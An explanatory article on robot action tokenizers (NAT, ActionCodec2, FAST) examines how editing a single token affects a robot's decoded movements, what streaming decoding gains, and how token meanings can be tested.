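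When the robot executes 16 of the 32 commands, the streaming software stops generating after seven tokens. Only those seven can then be edited, and an edit to any of them may affect the whole executed movement after its starting point. On a two-armed robot, NAT encodes each arm separately, so a decode-only edit to one arm's tokens does not change the other arm's commands.

The encoder separates different times less strictly. A coarse token averages two groups, so changing the second group of a demonstration can change token 1 and, through it, the reconstruction of the first group. We therefore can't infer which parts of the demonstration determined a token from which commands it can change.

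### ActionCodec2 fills one step at a time

ActionCodec2 stores one of a fixed set of small movements, called primitives, for each coordinate at each step. One primitive might be 10 millimetres to the left. There is no neural decoder. The encoder chooses each primitive by comparing the demonstrated position with the position the decoder will have reached, so each step corrects the rounding error from earlier ones.

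Dong and colleagues give an example with three movements of 3.4 millimetres and primitives 10 millimetres apart. Rounding each movement separately would give 0, 0 and 0, leaving the arm 10.2 millimetres behind. ActionCodec2 encodes the movements as 0, 10 and 0 instead, and the position error never exceeds 3.4 millimetres. With suitable primitives, this method keeps every encoded demonstration within a chosen tolerance, 5 millimetres by default.

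That tolerance does not cover edited strings. The encoder made the corrections and could not have done so without the demonstration, while the decoder only adds up the movements it receives. Changing the second primitive from 10 to 20 alters one command, but it leaves the arm 10 millimetres further along at every later step. A policy that continues from the edit could compensate with a shorter movement later, but it is not required to.

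ActionCodec2 shortens the string by merging primitives that often occur together into one token. A merged token might combine an upward movement with a wrist rotation, or repeat a movement over two steps. On the data used to build the tokenizer, 74.6% of tokens for gripper movement covered one active step (presumably a step with motion). On held-out recordings, 59.9% covered one active step and 14.7% covered four or more active steps.

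The decoder treats the chunk as a grid of empty slots, one for each coordinate at each step. It places tokens in order and releases a step once all its slots are full. A released command cannot change, which is the same one-way guarantee as in NAT. If a replacement token fills the same slots as the original, the edit changes only those slots. If it fills different slots, later tokens can collide with it or move to another step. For example, replacing a token that fills every slot of one step with one that fills every slot of two steps would delay the rest of the movement by one step.

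A second version stores changes in velocity. If an edit raises the velocity by 2 millimetres per step, every later command also rises by 2 millimetres unless a speed or workspace limit prevents it, and after ten steps the arm is 20 millimetres off. In the general-purpose tokenizers, this version scored 98.2% on LIBERO, compared with 96.7% for the version that stores movements, and 79.5% compared with 74.8% on LIBERO-Plus. It scored higher despite being less local, so locality is evidently not what makes a tokenizer easy for a policy to use.

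The table compares decode-only edits by the commands they can change.

| Edit | Time steps | Command dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One binned token | one | one |
| One FAST coefficient | all or nearly all | one |
| One control-point value in a cubic spline | up to four pieces of the curve | one |
| One FASTer token | possibly all | possibly all |
| One NAT token | its group or groups and all later steps | up to seven, on one arm |
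| One ActionCodec2 token, same slots | the steps it covers | the dimensions it covers |
| The same, with stored velocity | those steps and all later ones | the dimensions it covers, though rotations can mix |

### What streaming costs and gains

Looking only backwards seems to lower NAT's success rate only slightly. *NAT* reports 75.8% success on LIBERO-Long with the causal design and 77.5% with an otherwise similar design that could look ahead. The 95% intervals were ±3.6 and ±3.1 points, respectively, so the true drop could be zero or a few points.

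The gain in speed is much clearer. A VLA with 450 million parameters produced its first eight commands after 19.0 milliseconds and the full chunk after 39.5. A matching VLA with the general-purpose FAST tokenizer needed 97.5 milliseconds on average before the robot could start moving. Eight commands last 267 milliseconds on a robot that receives 30 per second, which leaves ample time to generate the remaining tokens.

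Dong and colleagues tested whether an earlier start improves success. They kept the LIBERO clock running while the policy computed, and the arm stood still whenever it had no command. The same trained ActionCodec2 policy succeeded in 91.0% of episodes when the software released each step as soon as it was ready, and in 73.1% when it held the steps until the whole chunk was ready. Releasing steps early cut the average wait for a first command from 1,023 to 122 milliseconds.

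Both conditions used the same policy and decoder, so the difference must come from timing. But part of the gain makes up for slow generation. When ActionCodec2 released whole chunks, it did worse than OAT (87.2%, with chunks arriving after about 661 milliseconds) and the original ActionCodec (84.5%, after about 574 milliseconds).

Step-by-step decoding also lets the policy react within a chunk. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues gave the policy the arm's measured position after every executed command, before it generated the next token. On tasks with randomly altered weights and friction, the success rate was 79.0% with this feedback and 64.7% without it. The policy with feedback had an extra round of training on demonstrations, which may account for some of the difference.

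The feedback gives an early token another way to affect later ones. An edited token moves the arm, the sensors register its new position, and the policy uses that position to choose the next token. Letting the policy continue after an edit therefore requires a robot or a simulator, even within one chunk. Replaying the original position readings would remove the effect of the arm's new position and leave only the policy's response to the changed token.

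### What a single token means

A researcher can assign a meaning to a token by recording when it occurs, or by inserting it and observing what changes. Recording alone can easily mislead. Suppose token 312 appears whenever the gripper closes around a cup. It might close the gripper, or it might slow the arm, which also happens just before a grasp. Inserting token 312 into strings where the gripper stays open would distinguish these possibilities.

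The overlap rate that Dong and colleagues measured for ActionCodec is evidence of the first kind. When they moved a 20-step window forward by one step, 72% of the tokens stayed the same at their positions, compared with 39% for binning. If each learned token described one brief moment, more of them should have changed. The tokens probably describe features that last for much of the window, although some of the overlap may come from training, which rewarded the tokenizer for giving neighbouring windows similar codes.

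In a different test, Dong and colleagues used ActionCodec to encode one second of movement from a WidowX arm, then decoded the same tokens with the settings for three other robot set-ups. The arms moved in similar ways, which suggests that the whole string of tokens describes a movement rather than a particular set of motor values. The test does not show what any one token contributes.

For ActionCodec2, the strongest evidence comes from language-model agents that wrote token sequences themselves. GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot that had to find the right order for three blocks by trial and error. The agent saved useful sequences as macros, each with a name and a description. One macro, "carry_slot_left", moves the closed gripper 10 centimetres sideways in 0.67 seconds, and the agent used it 15 times. As its library of macros grew over four rounds, the number of decisions per submitted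 answer fell from 17.0 to 8.3.

Running a macro is an intervention, so a badly wrong description would have caused visible mistakes. On a new task, Claude Opus 5.5 failed after 63 decisions without macros and succeeded after 16 with 13 macros from the library, though each condition had only one episode. However, the descriptions cover sequences of tokens, and many include conditions such as "verified grasp" or "clear route". The tokens determine the movement, but its result depends on the scene.

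ActionCodec2 tokens are easy to read because their designers defined them as physical movements, but tokens in a learned codebook have no predefined meaning. To test whether token 312 closes the gripper, for example, a researcher could write down that prediction, insert the token at one position in several hundred held-out strings, and count how often the gripper closes after decoding. Repeating the test at other positions would show whether the token's meaning depends on where it appears.

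### A small offset and a missed grasp

An edit that changes one part of a chunk can still change the rest of an episode. With a real arm, a policy using NAT placed grapes on a plate in two of ten attempts, and one using the general-purpose FAST tokenizer did so in seven of ten. In the failed NAT trials, the gripper did not appear to go low enough and closed above the grapes. The robot executed 16 commands before it could act on a new plan, so a small offset could persist until after the gripper had closed.

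Average error did not predict this. On the recorded data, the NAT policy's commands were closer to the demonstrations than the FAST policy's, with mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.038 respectively. An error of a few millimetres matters little on the way to the grapes but a lot when the fingers close, and the average weights both equally.

Suppose an experimenter edits one token and the gripper closes 8 millimetres too high, with every other command unchanged. The edited chunk differs only slightly from the original, and only for a few steps, but the robot misses grapes it would otherwise have picked up. The next camera images then differ from those in the unedited run, so the policy may lift the gripper and try again, or carry it empty to the plate. From then on, the edited and unedited runs may have no commands in common. A 5-centimetre detour early in the reach could have a much smaller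 effect, because the policy can correct it when it replans, much as the arm recovered from forced tokens in Chan and Kao's trials.

An edit to one chunk can also affect the next. To avoid jerks between chunks, NAT can encode the commands still in progress and use them as the first tokens of the next string. In tests of a fine-tuned policy, this cut the average jump between chunks from 0.126 to 0.065 in normalized units. If an edit changed the commands still in progress, the next string would begin with the edited commands, and the policy would continue from them.

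Safety checks can have an even larger effect. On the real arm, the software refused to run any chunk in which a joint command jumped by more than 0.3 radians from one step to the next. Changing a single target by that much would therefore cancel the whole chunk. An equally large edit spread over a smooth wave might pass the check, in which case the single-target edit would have the wider effect on the robot.

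An experimenter can separate these effects by running pairs of trials from the same simulator state, one with the edit and one without, and recording both the path up to the first replanning and the final outcome. Applying an edit of the same size early in the reach, just before the grasp, and after the grasp would show how much the outcome depends on timing.
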